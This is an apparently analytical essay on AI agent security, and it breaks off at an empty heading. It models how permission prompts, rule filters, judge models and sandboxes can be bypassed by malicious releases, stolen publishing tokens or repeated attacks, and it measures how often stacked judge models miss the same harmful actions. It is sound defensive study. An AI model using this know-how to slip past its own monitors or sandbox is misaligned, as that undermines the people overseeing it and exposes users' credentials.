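# Weakest-link effects in the security of AI agent systems, from build pipeline to runtime

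## The parts of an agent system and what its runtime controls take for granted

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an application interface. Its operators usually add runtime controls, which are safeguards that act while the agent is running. These include a prompt that asks the user for permission, a list of forbidden commands, a second model that reviews each action, and a sandbox. They all act at roughly the same point, between the model's decision and its effect on the machine. An attacker who gets in elsewhere, through the package that delivered the agent or a library inside it, may bypass them.

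That claim can be tested for one agent deployment and one harm, such as the theft of a developer's passwords and keys. The claim is that there is at least one component whose control alone would let an attacker cause the harm while every runtime control works as designed. A tester could plant a fake key, then replace components one at a time with a harmless dummy that tries to copy the key to the tester's own server. The claim is false for that deployment if some control stops the dummy wherever it sits, but it holds if the key gets out without any control failing, because nothing ever reached a control.

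### Model, harness, tools, memory, credentials

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its context, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examine the source code of eleven coding agents and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness they found has about 100 lines of code, and several have more than half a million. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) divide the harness into eight components, including memory, tool interfaces, permissions and sandboxing, and argue that much of an agent's attack surface lies in the harness.

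Tools are the actions the model can ask the harness to take. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, and the harness carries it out. Some tools come with the harness. Others come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Tools can also come from skills, which are folders of instructions and code that an agent loads to gain an ability. Memory is whatever the harness keeps between sessions and feeds back to the model.

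An agent system also includes credentials, the keys and tokens that let the agent act as its user. A coding agent's credentials tend to be powerful. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs, so malicious code on a developer's machine can reach production systems and sensitive data.

### What each runtime control can stop

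Course slides from UT Austin divide runtime controls into those that limit what an agent can access and those that determine when it must ask permission. A sandbox is the first kind and works at the level of the operating system. Permission prompts, rule filters and judge models are mostly the second kind.

A permission prompt shows a person the action that the model has proposed so that they can stop it if they recognise it as wrong, which is the hard part. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of these prompts, and over time some stop paying close attention to what they approve.

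A rule filter compares the text of a proposed tool call with patterns that determine whether the call is allowed, blocked or referred to the user. The harness does the comparing, so the model can't override the result. But a pattern covers the usual way of writing a command, and a command written differently can start the same program. According to Anthropic's manual for the permission rules in Claude Code, a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program".

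A judge model is a second language model that checks whether a proposed action fits what the user asked for. It can stop an action that no pattern anticipates. In Claude Code, the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge, and removes tool output because that is where hostile text enters. When Anthropic tested a version built on its model Sonnet 4.6, the judge let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes. File reads and edits inside the project skip the judge. The judge's default instructions also make an exception for installing packages that the project already lists as dependencies, which is sensible for daily work.

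In a sandbox, the operating system blocks running processes from accessing files and networks outside set limits, regardless of the command's purpose or how harmless it looks. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working directory but can read almost the whole computer, including the files where cloud and server keys are usually stored, unless someone adds those files to a deny list. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox.

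The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods, built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments) run directly on the user's machine. An agent can therefore reach the same secret file through the shell or the file tools, and guidance from the University of Vermont warns that a control on one path doesn't automatically cover the other. Gertler and colleagues separate permissions from sandboxing in their scheme for a similar reason. A process can destroy files it is allowed to write to even if the sandbox is intact, and an approval policy can't contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

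Products vary widely in how many of these controls they have. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both apply fixed rules first, then a judge model, then a user prompt or operating-system sandbox as a backstop. Five of the eleven systems they studied have no built-in sandbox. A sixth, Hermes, leaves isolation to whichever container or remote machine the user chooses.

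### From the running program back to its source

Much of this protection is software that reaches the user's machine in the same delivery as the agent. It helps to trace that delivery backwards from the running program.

The most recent step is usually an update. According to Anthropic's setup guide, Claude Code's standard installation checks for new versions at startup and periodically while running, downloads them in the background and switches to them at the next start. By default it takes each release immediately, but users can choose a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind. The model isn't involved in updates, and an update isn't a tool call, so the rule filter and the judge don't check it.

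Installing a tool can run code before the tool has ever started. Claude Code, for example, can be installed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A registry is a public or private store from which people and programs install packages, extensions or skills. A package can include an install script, which runs automatically during installation, normally with the rights of whoever ran the installation. Claude Code's own install script simply links the right program file into place. *SoK*, a survey of agent supply chains by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), adds that a user or an agent can pick a good tool and, by installing it, run the code of a malicious package on which the tool depends.

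To publish a new version to the registry, a person or program commonly presents a publishing token, a secret that lets its holder upload under the package's name. Anyone who steals a copy of the token can do the same. In many projects the token is stored in the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published package, along with the tests, caches and credentials they use. Anyone who can alter one of those steps may be able to alter the package or take the token.

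The pipeline draws on the agent's own source code and on its dependencies, the libraries that other people write and maintain. Agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python packages, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), and hostile code can enter through a package with a lookalike name, a maintainer's hijacked account or a bad update to a legitimate library. The source code, along with all the people and machines that have permission to change it, is the part of the system furthest from the runtime.

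Signatures solve part of this problem. Anthropic publishes a signed list of checksums, or digital fingerprints, for its program files, so a user who checks can confirm that a file is the one the company released. This detects a file that someone swapped on the way to the user, but not malicious code that was added before the company signed.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of a language-model system into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. It places tampered files and vulnerable dependencies under packaging, and insecure updates under deployment. The runtime controls described above belong mostly to two other stages, prompting and tool execution. An agent can also acquire parts after installation by fetching a document, a tool or a whole package during a task. Yang and colleagues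 contrast this with conventional software, whose developers can list and check its dependencies beforehand.

### The trusted computing base

In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the set of all components that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not that component deserves trust.

Researchers define an agent's trusted computing base differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the security policy, and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action. It excludes the model, which it treats as potentially hostile. The design also requires complete mediation, meaning that every request must go through the monitor. By contrast,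 *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents' tools and autonomy, includes the model's weights and system prompt, along with the stores that hold secrets and the services that issue credentials.

The position paper assumes an attacker who controls web pages, documents, repository content or tool outputs, and who needs no prior compromise of the trusted computing base. That's reasonable for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The paper lists resistance to tampering among its principles, but its analysis assumes that the monitor was sound when delivered, and an attack through the package or the pipeline invalidates that assumption.

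An agent runtime can depend on many components even when its designers try to keep them few. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness for agents that extend their own software. Its designers tried to depend on as little code as possible, but they still list the compiler and proof checker for the Lean programming language, six short C files, the Linux kernel, four helper programs, a bundle of certificate authorities, the model provider's interface and the human who grants permissions. *Agent libOS* (2026), another agent runtime, depends on components including the Python interpreter and, when its graphical interface is enabled, that interface's entire dependency supply chain.

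A designer can leave most of the harness off the list, as *AGATE* (2026) does for a defence that checks actions where tools run. But the checks still need the harness to intercept tool calls and deliver genuine approvals, and the paper says that the exclusion "does not remove these dependencies".

### A running example

Suppose a developer installs a coding agent from a public registry and leaves automatic updates on. The agent's runtime controls are a rule filter, a judge model and a sandbox around shell commands, with settings much like Claude Code's defaults. The agent runs under the developer's own account, so it holds the developer's credentials, which an attacker wants. These include a key to the company's cloud account, a token for its source repositories and login keys for its servers.

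| Control | What it inspects | What must already be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | The text of each proposed tool call | The harness that does the comparing; the settings that hold the rules; any add-on that can overrule them; the programs behind permitted commands |
| Judge model | The user's messages and the proposed tool calls | The harness that assembles this record and obeys the verdict; the judge's provider and the connection to it; the packages on the project's dependency list |
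| Sandbox | File and network access by shell commands and the programs they start | The operating system; the sandbox software and its network proxy; the harness that switches the sandbox on; whatever runs outside it, including file tools and MCP servers |

The entry about add-ons is plausible given how Claude Code works. An installed extension of the kind Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

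The harness appears in every row. If a malicious release of the agent reaches the registry and the automatic update fetches it, then from the next start the attacker controls the program that reads the rules, consults the judge and launches the sandbox. That program can open the credential files directly, without making a tool call for the filter to match or the judge to review, or running a shell command for the sandbox to confine.

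Now suppose the malicious package is a dependency of the project the agent is working on, and the agent installs it with a shell command. The judge makes an exception for listed packages, so it doesn't stop the install. The sandbox still applies, because the install script runs as a child of that command. Under the default settings, the script could read the keys but could contact only servers that the user or an administrator has allowed. One layer therefore still restricts the package when it is a dependency of the project, but none would if it were a dependency of the agent itself.

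### Chains and stacks

In a chain, any one failure is enough for the attacker. In a stack of layers, all of them must fail.

Yang and colleagues list four conditions for safe tool use: the tool is the one it appears to be, its function matches the request, its authority is limited, and its code is intact. These conditions form a chain, because breaking any one of them can cause harm. Claude Code's auto mode, in which the judge replaces the permission prompt, has a stack. A scanner first screens what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything suspicious. A hidden instruction has to get past the scanner and then lead the agent to an action the judge accepts.

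Real agent systems combine stacks and chains. When a hostile web page tries to misdirect the example agent, the filter, the judge and the sandbox form a stack, though an incomplete one, because calls to a file tool don't go through the sandbox. That whole stack is one link in a chain that also includes the publishing token, the pipeline, the registry and every library inside the agent. Adding a fourth layer of the same sort, perhaps a second judge, might strengthen that link but would not make the publishing token harder to steal.

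An operator can move some of these boundaries. Several of the methods in Anthropic's comparison allow the entire agent process to run inside a container or a virtual machine. A malicious release from the registry then starts inside limits it didn't set, so the attacker has another layer to get past. However, the container software becomes part of the trusted computing base. And if the container also holds the developer's keys and has an open network connection, the corrupted agent can still read the keys and send them out.

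## When the weakest component decides the outcome

Simple probability is enough to calculate how much a second judge model would add to the example agent's security, given how likely an attacker is to succeed by each route.

### Layers and routes in numbers

Take the stack of layers first. If layer i misses a fraction mᵢ of harmful actions, the chance that an action gets past all n layers is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

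The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning an action that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Real layers often miss the same attacks (the subject of the next section), so the product tends to be too low.

Now suppose an attacker has several independent routes and needs only one of them, and route i succeeds with probability pᵢ. The attacker fails only if every route fails, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

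P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose each of the developer's three controls in the running example misses 10% of harmful actions. A hostile web page that tries to misdirect the agent then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Suppose also that an attacker has a 2% chance of stealing the token that the agent's vendor uses to publish new versions, and that a malicious version published with it takes the developer's keys without passing through any of the controls. The chance that at least one of these attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or about 2.1%.

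| Change | Front route | Token route | Total | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2% | 2.10% | |
| Halve every control's miss rate | 0.0125% | 2% | 2.01% | 4% |
| Add a fourth control that misses 10% | 0.01% | 2% | 2.01% | 4% |
| Make the controls perfect | 0% | 2% | 2.00% | 5% |
| Halve the chance of token theft | 0.1% | 1% | 1.10% | 48% |

Halving all three miss rates makes the front route eight times less likely to succeed but barely lowers the total, because the front route contributes so little to it. Even perfect controls on that route would lower the total by only 5%.

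The total risk is at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities. When one route is much more likely than the rest, the total is close to that route's probability, and the saying about the weakest link is nearly right. The saying is less helpful when many routes carry similar small risks. If an agent includes 50 libraries and each has a 0.1% chance of delivering hostile code, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one will. That is more than twice the risk from the token, even though none of the libraries is especially weak, and fixing any one of them would barely reduce the total.

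### The cheapest route

So far the attacker has behaved like bad luck, striking each route with a fixed probability. A determined attacker chooses. Suppose they know what every step would cost them in money, time or risk of arrest. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the cost of breaching the system is the cost of the cheapest route:

C = min over routes r of (sum of step costs in r)

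Suppose each of the three controls takes 40 units of effort to defeat, so the front route takes 120. Stealing the token takes 10 and publishing a malicious version with it takes 5, so an attacker can compromise the system through the token route with only 15. If the developer doubles the strength of every control, the front route takes 240, but the attacker still needs only 15. Doubling the effort required for the token route raises that minimum to 30.

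This continues only until the token route costs more than 120. From then on the front route is the cheapest, and further spending on the token is the waste. How far to go depends on the prize. If the developer's keys are worth 100 to the attacker, a defender wants every route to cost more than that. The front route already does, so all the remaining work is on the token. (The calculation gets harder when routes share steps, which a later section on mapping dependencies covers.)

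Defences can make up for each other when they are layered so that an attacker must get past all of them, but not when each guards a separate route. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) gives the extreme case of two defences, one that always fails and one that never does. Their average failure rate is 50%, but layered together they stop every attack. If they guard separate routes, the attacker gets in through the one whose defence always fails.

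### Who invests in the weakest link

The parts of an agent system usually belong to different people, which makes their security a public good. Everyone who depends on the system benefits from it, whether or not they contributed. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest.

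Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems and explained them with city walls. If all the builders contribute to the strength of a single wall, their total effort matters. If the wall varies in height, the weakest link decides the outcome, because the enemy comes over the lowest part. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. An agent's supply chain resembles the uneven wall, since a vendor, a registry and the maintainers of many libraries each look after a different part. A stack of runtime controls is closer to the several walls.

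In Varian's model, each party chooses how much effort to make. Effort raises the probability that the system works, but each unit costs party i an amount cᵢ, and a working system is worth vᵢ to them. Varian looks for Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own effort. When efforts add up, and also under the best-shot rule, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost makes all the effort and everyone else free rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level and the others match it, because extra effort would not make the system safer.

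For example, suppose a system works with probability 1 − e^(−x) when the effective effort is x, and each party pays 1 per unit of its own effort. A working system is worth 100 to the agent's vendor and 5 to a volunteer who maintains one of its libraries. Each party wants to add effort until the chance of failure falls to its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it gets from a working system, which is 1% for the vendor and 20% for the volunteer. If efforts added up, the vendor would do all the work and the system would fail 1% of the time. Under the weakest-link rule, it fails 20% of the time in the best equilibrium, and more often in equilibria where each party does less because the other does. If the two maximised their joint benefit, the failure rate would be 2/105, or about 1.9%.

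The vendor in this example would gladly do more if its own extra effort helped, and it could even come out ahead by paying for the volunteer's extra work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in experiments that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. So the trouble with a weak link is mainly that the person responsible for it has little to gain from strengthening it, or finds it expensive.

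Varian also shows that adding parties makes this worse if their costs of effort differ. A larger group is more likely to include a party that finds effort very costly, and under the weakest-link rule that party's effort determines the outcome for everyone. An AI agent that depends on dozens of libraries from dozens of maintainers has this problem. If all the parties have the same costs and values, the number of parties makes no difference, and the best equilibrium is also what a planner acting for the whole group would choose.

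The law can change these incentives, but the right rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When efforts add up, Varian finds that it works to make the party who can prevent failure at the lowest cost liable for everyone's losses. This strict liability generally fails when security depends on the weakest link, because several parties have to make an effort at once. For that case, Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short of it pays for the damage if the system fails. Each party's best choice is then to meet the standard, as long as the others do too.

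### Waiting for the attacker to find it

The parties in Varian's model know what their effort will achieve, but someone defending an agent system often doesn't know which of its many parts would be cheapest to attack. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this problem. A defender faces several possible threats and can block each one by paying for a particular defence. The defender has only a rough estimate of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows the real costs. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack that is still open, if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it before the next round.

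Böhme and Moore consider an asset worth $1 million that faces 25 threats, with a loss of $25,000 from each successful attack. A defender who knows the attack costs exactly should buy 11 defences at the start, after which no attack occurs. With moderate uncertainty (1 on the model's scale), a defender who can add defences later should start with 9 and accept attacks in about 6% of rounds. With high uncertainty (8 on the same scale), that defender should start with 3 and accept attacks in about a third of rounds. A defender who has only one chance to buy defences buys 12 under moderate uncertainty, one more than under certainty, but buys none at higher levels because they don't know which ones would be worth the money.

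Waiting helps because an attack shows which link was weakest, so the defender can spend money there instead of on threats that may never come. At moderate uncertainty, defenders who can wait earn a return of about 53% on their security spending, compared with 31% for those who must decide everything at the start. Böhme and Moore give British banks as a real example. When the banks introduced cards with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, and fraudsters turned to foreign cash machines and to purchases where nobody sees the card. The banks then began giving customers devices that check the PIN for online payments as well.

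This argument is persuasive for losses like card fraud, where each incident is small and the bank can see it, but weaker for the developer's keys. An attacker who copies a company's source code or customer data keeps the copy after the company fixes the flaw, and a single theft may cost far more than a few percent of what the defender is protecting. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's private costs, and say that public policy may still need to correct for the harm to others. If an agent's vendor waits to see whether anyone steals its publishing token, most of the damage falls on users who had no say in the decision.

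### Attackers who miss the weakest point

All of this assumes that attackers find the weakest link, but most people online have an obvious weak point that nobody exploits. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from this puzzle. It cites both a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and estimates that fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year.

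They attribute this to scale. An attacker targeting one person will compare all the ways in and choose the one with the best chance of success for its cost, which is that person's weakest link. But two billion people can't each have such an attacker. Someone attacking a crowd has to use one method on everybody, and that method must earn more on average than it costs. A thief who learns the name of someone's dog may be able to guess their bank password, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than it could earn. The crowd's attacker faces roughly the sum of everyone's defensive efforts, so a person with a weak password may be safe because other people's defences have made the attack unprofitable.

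*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes a further obstacle for attackers, the cost of finding victims worth attacking. If one target in 10,000 would be profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, they must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Without one, they will spend more on failures than they earn from successes, and many weak targets will escape attack.

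Florêncio and Herley exclude from their argument attackers who want a particular victim, attackers with motives other than money, and advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-resourced groups. They also write about consumers, not companies. A developer with keys to a company's production systems is a more attractive target than an average internet user, and may well be targeted individually.

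More importantly, the publishing token reverses the scale argument. Herley calls an attack scalable when reaching twice as many victims costs much less than twice as much. A malicious release of a popular agent fits this definition well, since it costs about the same whether ten machines install it or a million. The attacker needs to know nothing about those machines. Individual users' care over their filters and sandboxes makes no difference, because the release doesn't pass through those controls, so only the vendor's effort counts. Herley argued in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that an attacker who goes after chosen targets needs their value to be visible and concentrated in a few of them. A vendor whose agent has many users meets both conditions.

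There's a second reason why a weak link may not decide the outcome, which is that someone may notice the attack in time. Florêncio and Herley include this in their formula for a user's expected loss. Written with the symbols used above, it is

(1 − s) × P × L + D

where P is the chance that at least one attack gets through, L is the loss if that happens, D is what the user spends on defence, and s is the chance that somebody else, such as a bank, steps in before the loss occurs. In the running example, suppose the company's cloud provider has an even chance of spotting a stolen key and blocking it before the thief does any harm. The chance of harm then falls from 2.1% to about 1.05%, a slightly better result than halving the risk of token theft. The alarm works regardless of how the thief got the key, so it is a layer on every route at once.

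An essay from Radboud University on the *weakest link fallacy* makes a similar point about cloned or abused cards. Card readers keep a list of invalid numbers, so a fraudster can use a bad card only until the next update, which is usually soon enough to limit the damage. The essay concludes that a well-designed system generally survives the failure of its weakest link. That conclusion is reasonable for card payments. Herley notes that banks can also reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. For an agent system, whether the conclusion holds depends on what the attacker wants. A company can cancel a stolen key within minutes of noticing the theft, but it can't recall a file that the attacker has already copied. Scalable attacks at least tend to be discovered quickly, because one of the many victims is likely to notice.

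The easiest route into a system determines how secure it is only under certain conditions. An attacker has to want this target, or a component that it shares with many others. They also have to know about the route, or be able to find it with less effort than it would save them, and have the skills to use it. The harm has to be complete before anyone can detect and undo it. A theft of secrets through an agent's release process comes close to meeting all these conditions, while an attack on one hobbyist's badly configured sandbox usually doesn't.

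### What automated search changes

The earlier cost example left out what the attacker spends to find the cheap route. If discovering the flaw that exposes the publishing token costs 150 units, the token route costs 165 in all, and the front route is cheaper at 120. Doubling the runtime controls then raises the cost of the cheapest route from 120 to 165. If an automated tool cuts the search cost to 20, the token route costs only 35, and doubling the controls doesn't make the cheapest route any more expensive. The weakest link has moved from the front route to the token route, although neither the agent nor its defences have changed.

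Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will lower costs of this kind. Human attackers have tended to look for one hard-to-find flaw in a product with millions of users, because that many potential victims justify the work. A language model could instead find thousands of easy flaws in products that have only thousands of users each. An agent's smaller dependencies are such products, and some may have been safe mainly because nobody had looked for their flaws. Carlini and colleagues also expect models to tailor attacks to each victim, which would weaken the protection that Florêncio and Herley found in crowds. In May 2025 they considered some of these attacks still too expensive to use widely. Models have become much more capable since then, so cost is probably less of a barrier now.

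Automation also lets an attacker try more often. The front route's 0.1% was the chance for a single attempt. Lohn gives the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past n independent defences, each of which fails with probability p:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With three controls that each miss 10% of attacks, about 20 attempts raise the front route's chance of success to 2%, the same as the token route's, and 1,000 attempts raise it to 63%. At that point the runtime controls are the weak link, and the advice from the first table no longer applies. This works only if the attempts differ from one another. Lohn observes that the copies of a worm today tend to all succeed or all fail against a given target because they all try the same thing, and that AI could vary what they try.

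Lohn's conclusion is still fairly hopeful for defenders, because the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the example, a fourth control that misses 10% would reduce the 63% to under 10%, and a fifth would reduce it to 1%. But this holds only if the layers are independent, and only for attacks that have to pass through the stack.

Attackers who learn from their failures need fewer attempts. Lohn considers an attacker who keeps trying each defence until it breaks and can then get past it every time. This attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before getting through all the defences, or 27 times for the three controls. An attacker who had to beat all three in a single attempt would fail 999 times on average. The defender's best hope is then to notice the attempts. If each of the 27 failures has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker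 has about a 25% chance of finishing unseen. Someone who steals a publishing token may make few or no attempts against the runtime controls, so alarms on those controls would have little to detect.

Defenders can search for flaws too. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to security work that developers do before releasing their software. Such work makes defenders less uncertain about where the flaws are and makes attacks more expensive. Böhme and Moore's figures suggest how much less uncertainty could help. For a defender who can respond over time, reducing uncertainty from 4 to 1 lowers the share of rounds with an attack from 16% to 6% and raises the return on security spending from 35% to 53%. Their model assumes the attacker knows every cost from the start, so better search can help only the defender. Real attackers start with less knowledge, so they also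 gain from better search.

Who acts on the results probably determines which side gains more. An agent's vendor can search its own code and pipeline and fix what it finds. It can also search the libraries it depends on, but a maintainer often has to make the fix and may have little reason to hurry, like the party with the lowest ratio of value to cost in Varian's model.

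## Why stacked safeguards miss the same attacks

The previous section put the chance that a hostile web page gets past the developer's three controls at 0.1%, by multiplying three miss rates of 10%. That is correct only if the controls' errors are independent. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that both let through, is

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

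where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the layers are independent, and 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. Two layers that each miss 10% let through 1% together if ρ is 0 and 4.6% if ρ is 0.4. If ρ is 1 they let through the full 10%, so the second layer adds nothing.

Two layers' misses can be correlated even if the layers share no code or data, because some attacks are hard for both to recognise. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each layer misses 82% of the hard attacks and 2% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers miss hard attacks independently of each other, both miss about 67% of them, and the joint miss rate is 6.8% instead of the 1% expected if all attacks were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee developed this kind of model in 1985 for separately written programs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies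 it to AI models that write code and AI models that check it, and argues that if both learned from the same data, the checker will tend to overlook the flaws that the writer tends to produce.

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model. They divide each layer's failures into those peculiar to that layer and those with a common cause, which is one fault or shared dependency that disables several layers at once. The beta factor, β, is the share of failures with a common cause. If n layers each miss a fraction p, the joint miss rate is roughly

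P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the joint miss rate can never fall below βp. If each layer misses 10% and β is 0.1, that floor is 1%, or ten times what three independent layers would let through. The harness in the running example is a common cause in the strictest sense, because a corrupted harness can disable the filter, the judge and the sandbox together. (A later section covers infrastructure that many sandboxes share.)

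### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers of safety-critical software once hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Airbus used a two-program form in the flap controls of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used one in its signalling around Gothenburg.

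In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program ran on the same million random test cases. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answers on 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed on two of those tests.

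About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle between them, but allowed for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that indicate a line. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also describes different faults, in apparently unrelated parts of different programs, that made the programs fail on the same input. Looking for shared bugs is therefore not enough to show that two programs fail independently; someone also has to run them on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

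The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. The result does hold when AI coding agents write that program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed an initial test. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs by different agents, or in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs took a shortcut and calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

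### Rules and judges on the same 560 actions

Runtime controls have a different job from these programs, so their errors might be less alike. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this with 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a control should block. The study tested one rule layer, which compares the text of an action with 174 patterns, and four judge models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

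Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 harmful actions. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 1.1%, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. The rule layer alone did slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%. But the rule layer and Opus both missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Someone already using Opus would therefore benefit much more from adding the rule layer than from adding Haiku.

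Yang expresses this as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, meaning how many independent layers it would take to get the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. If the layers are independent, P is g multiplied by itself once for each layer, so n is simply the number of layers. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105, and ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3. For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and ln(0.0125)/ln(0.119) is about 2.1. The second judge is worth about a third of an independent layer, and the rule layer is worth a whole one. (The value above 2 is probably chance, since the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5.)

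The beta-factor formula gives a similar result. It fits the Haiku and Opus data if β is about 0.46, which means that adding more judges of the same kind could not bring the joint miss rate much below 4.8%. When Yang added Sonnet as a third judge, the number of actions missed by every judge fell only from 29 to 26, a joint miss rate of 4.6%.

These figures depend on what happens after a control refers an action to a person. Each control could answer "review" instead of allowing or blocking, and the counts so far treat that answer as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave it for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other control. If nobody reviews those actions, or the reviewer waves them through, they are misses, and GPT-5.5's own miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%. Yang therefore reports both counts:

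| Stack | Missed by all (review = catch) | Equivalent layers | Missed by all (review = miss) | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 1.40 | 31 | 1.34 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku together look about as safe as the rule layer and Opus if a request for review counts as a catch, but they let through more than four times as many harmful actions if it counts as a miss. Changing how reviews are counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and each time counting them as catches favoured the judge that asks for review most often. Counting them as misses seems wiser for a coding agent, given how many permission prompts users accept. By that count, any two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4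 layers, and the rule layer with one judge is equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the stack. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the pack caught no action that had got past any combination of three judges. The new rules caught actions that were already easy for the judges to catch.

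The rule layer's result is not a guarantee. Nobody in the study rewrote an action to get past the controls. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, and then concentrate on the judge. The actions also came from the same project as the rules, and the developers had added rules after seeing some of those actions. The rule layer missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set from areas the rules don't usually cover, including build systems and package supply chains. Yang also tested the layers on risky code from another team's benchmark, and every layer missed most cases. On that benchmark, the rule layer's errors were only about halfway from complete overlap with the judges' errors to independence.

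Even on the main data, Yang's test detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but this does not establish that they are independent. With only seven joint misses, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. This problem gets worse as systems get safer, because joint failures become too rare to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

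### Attacking the layers and the whole stack

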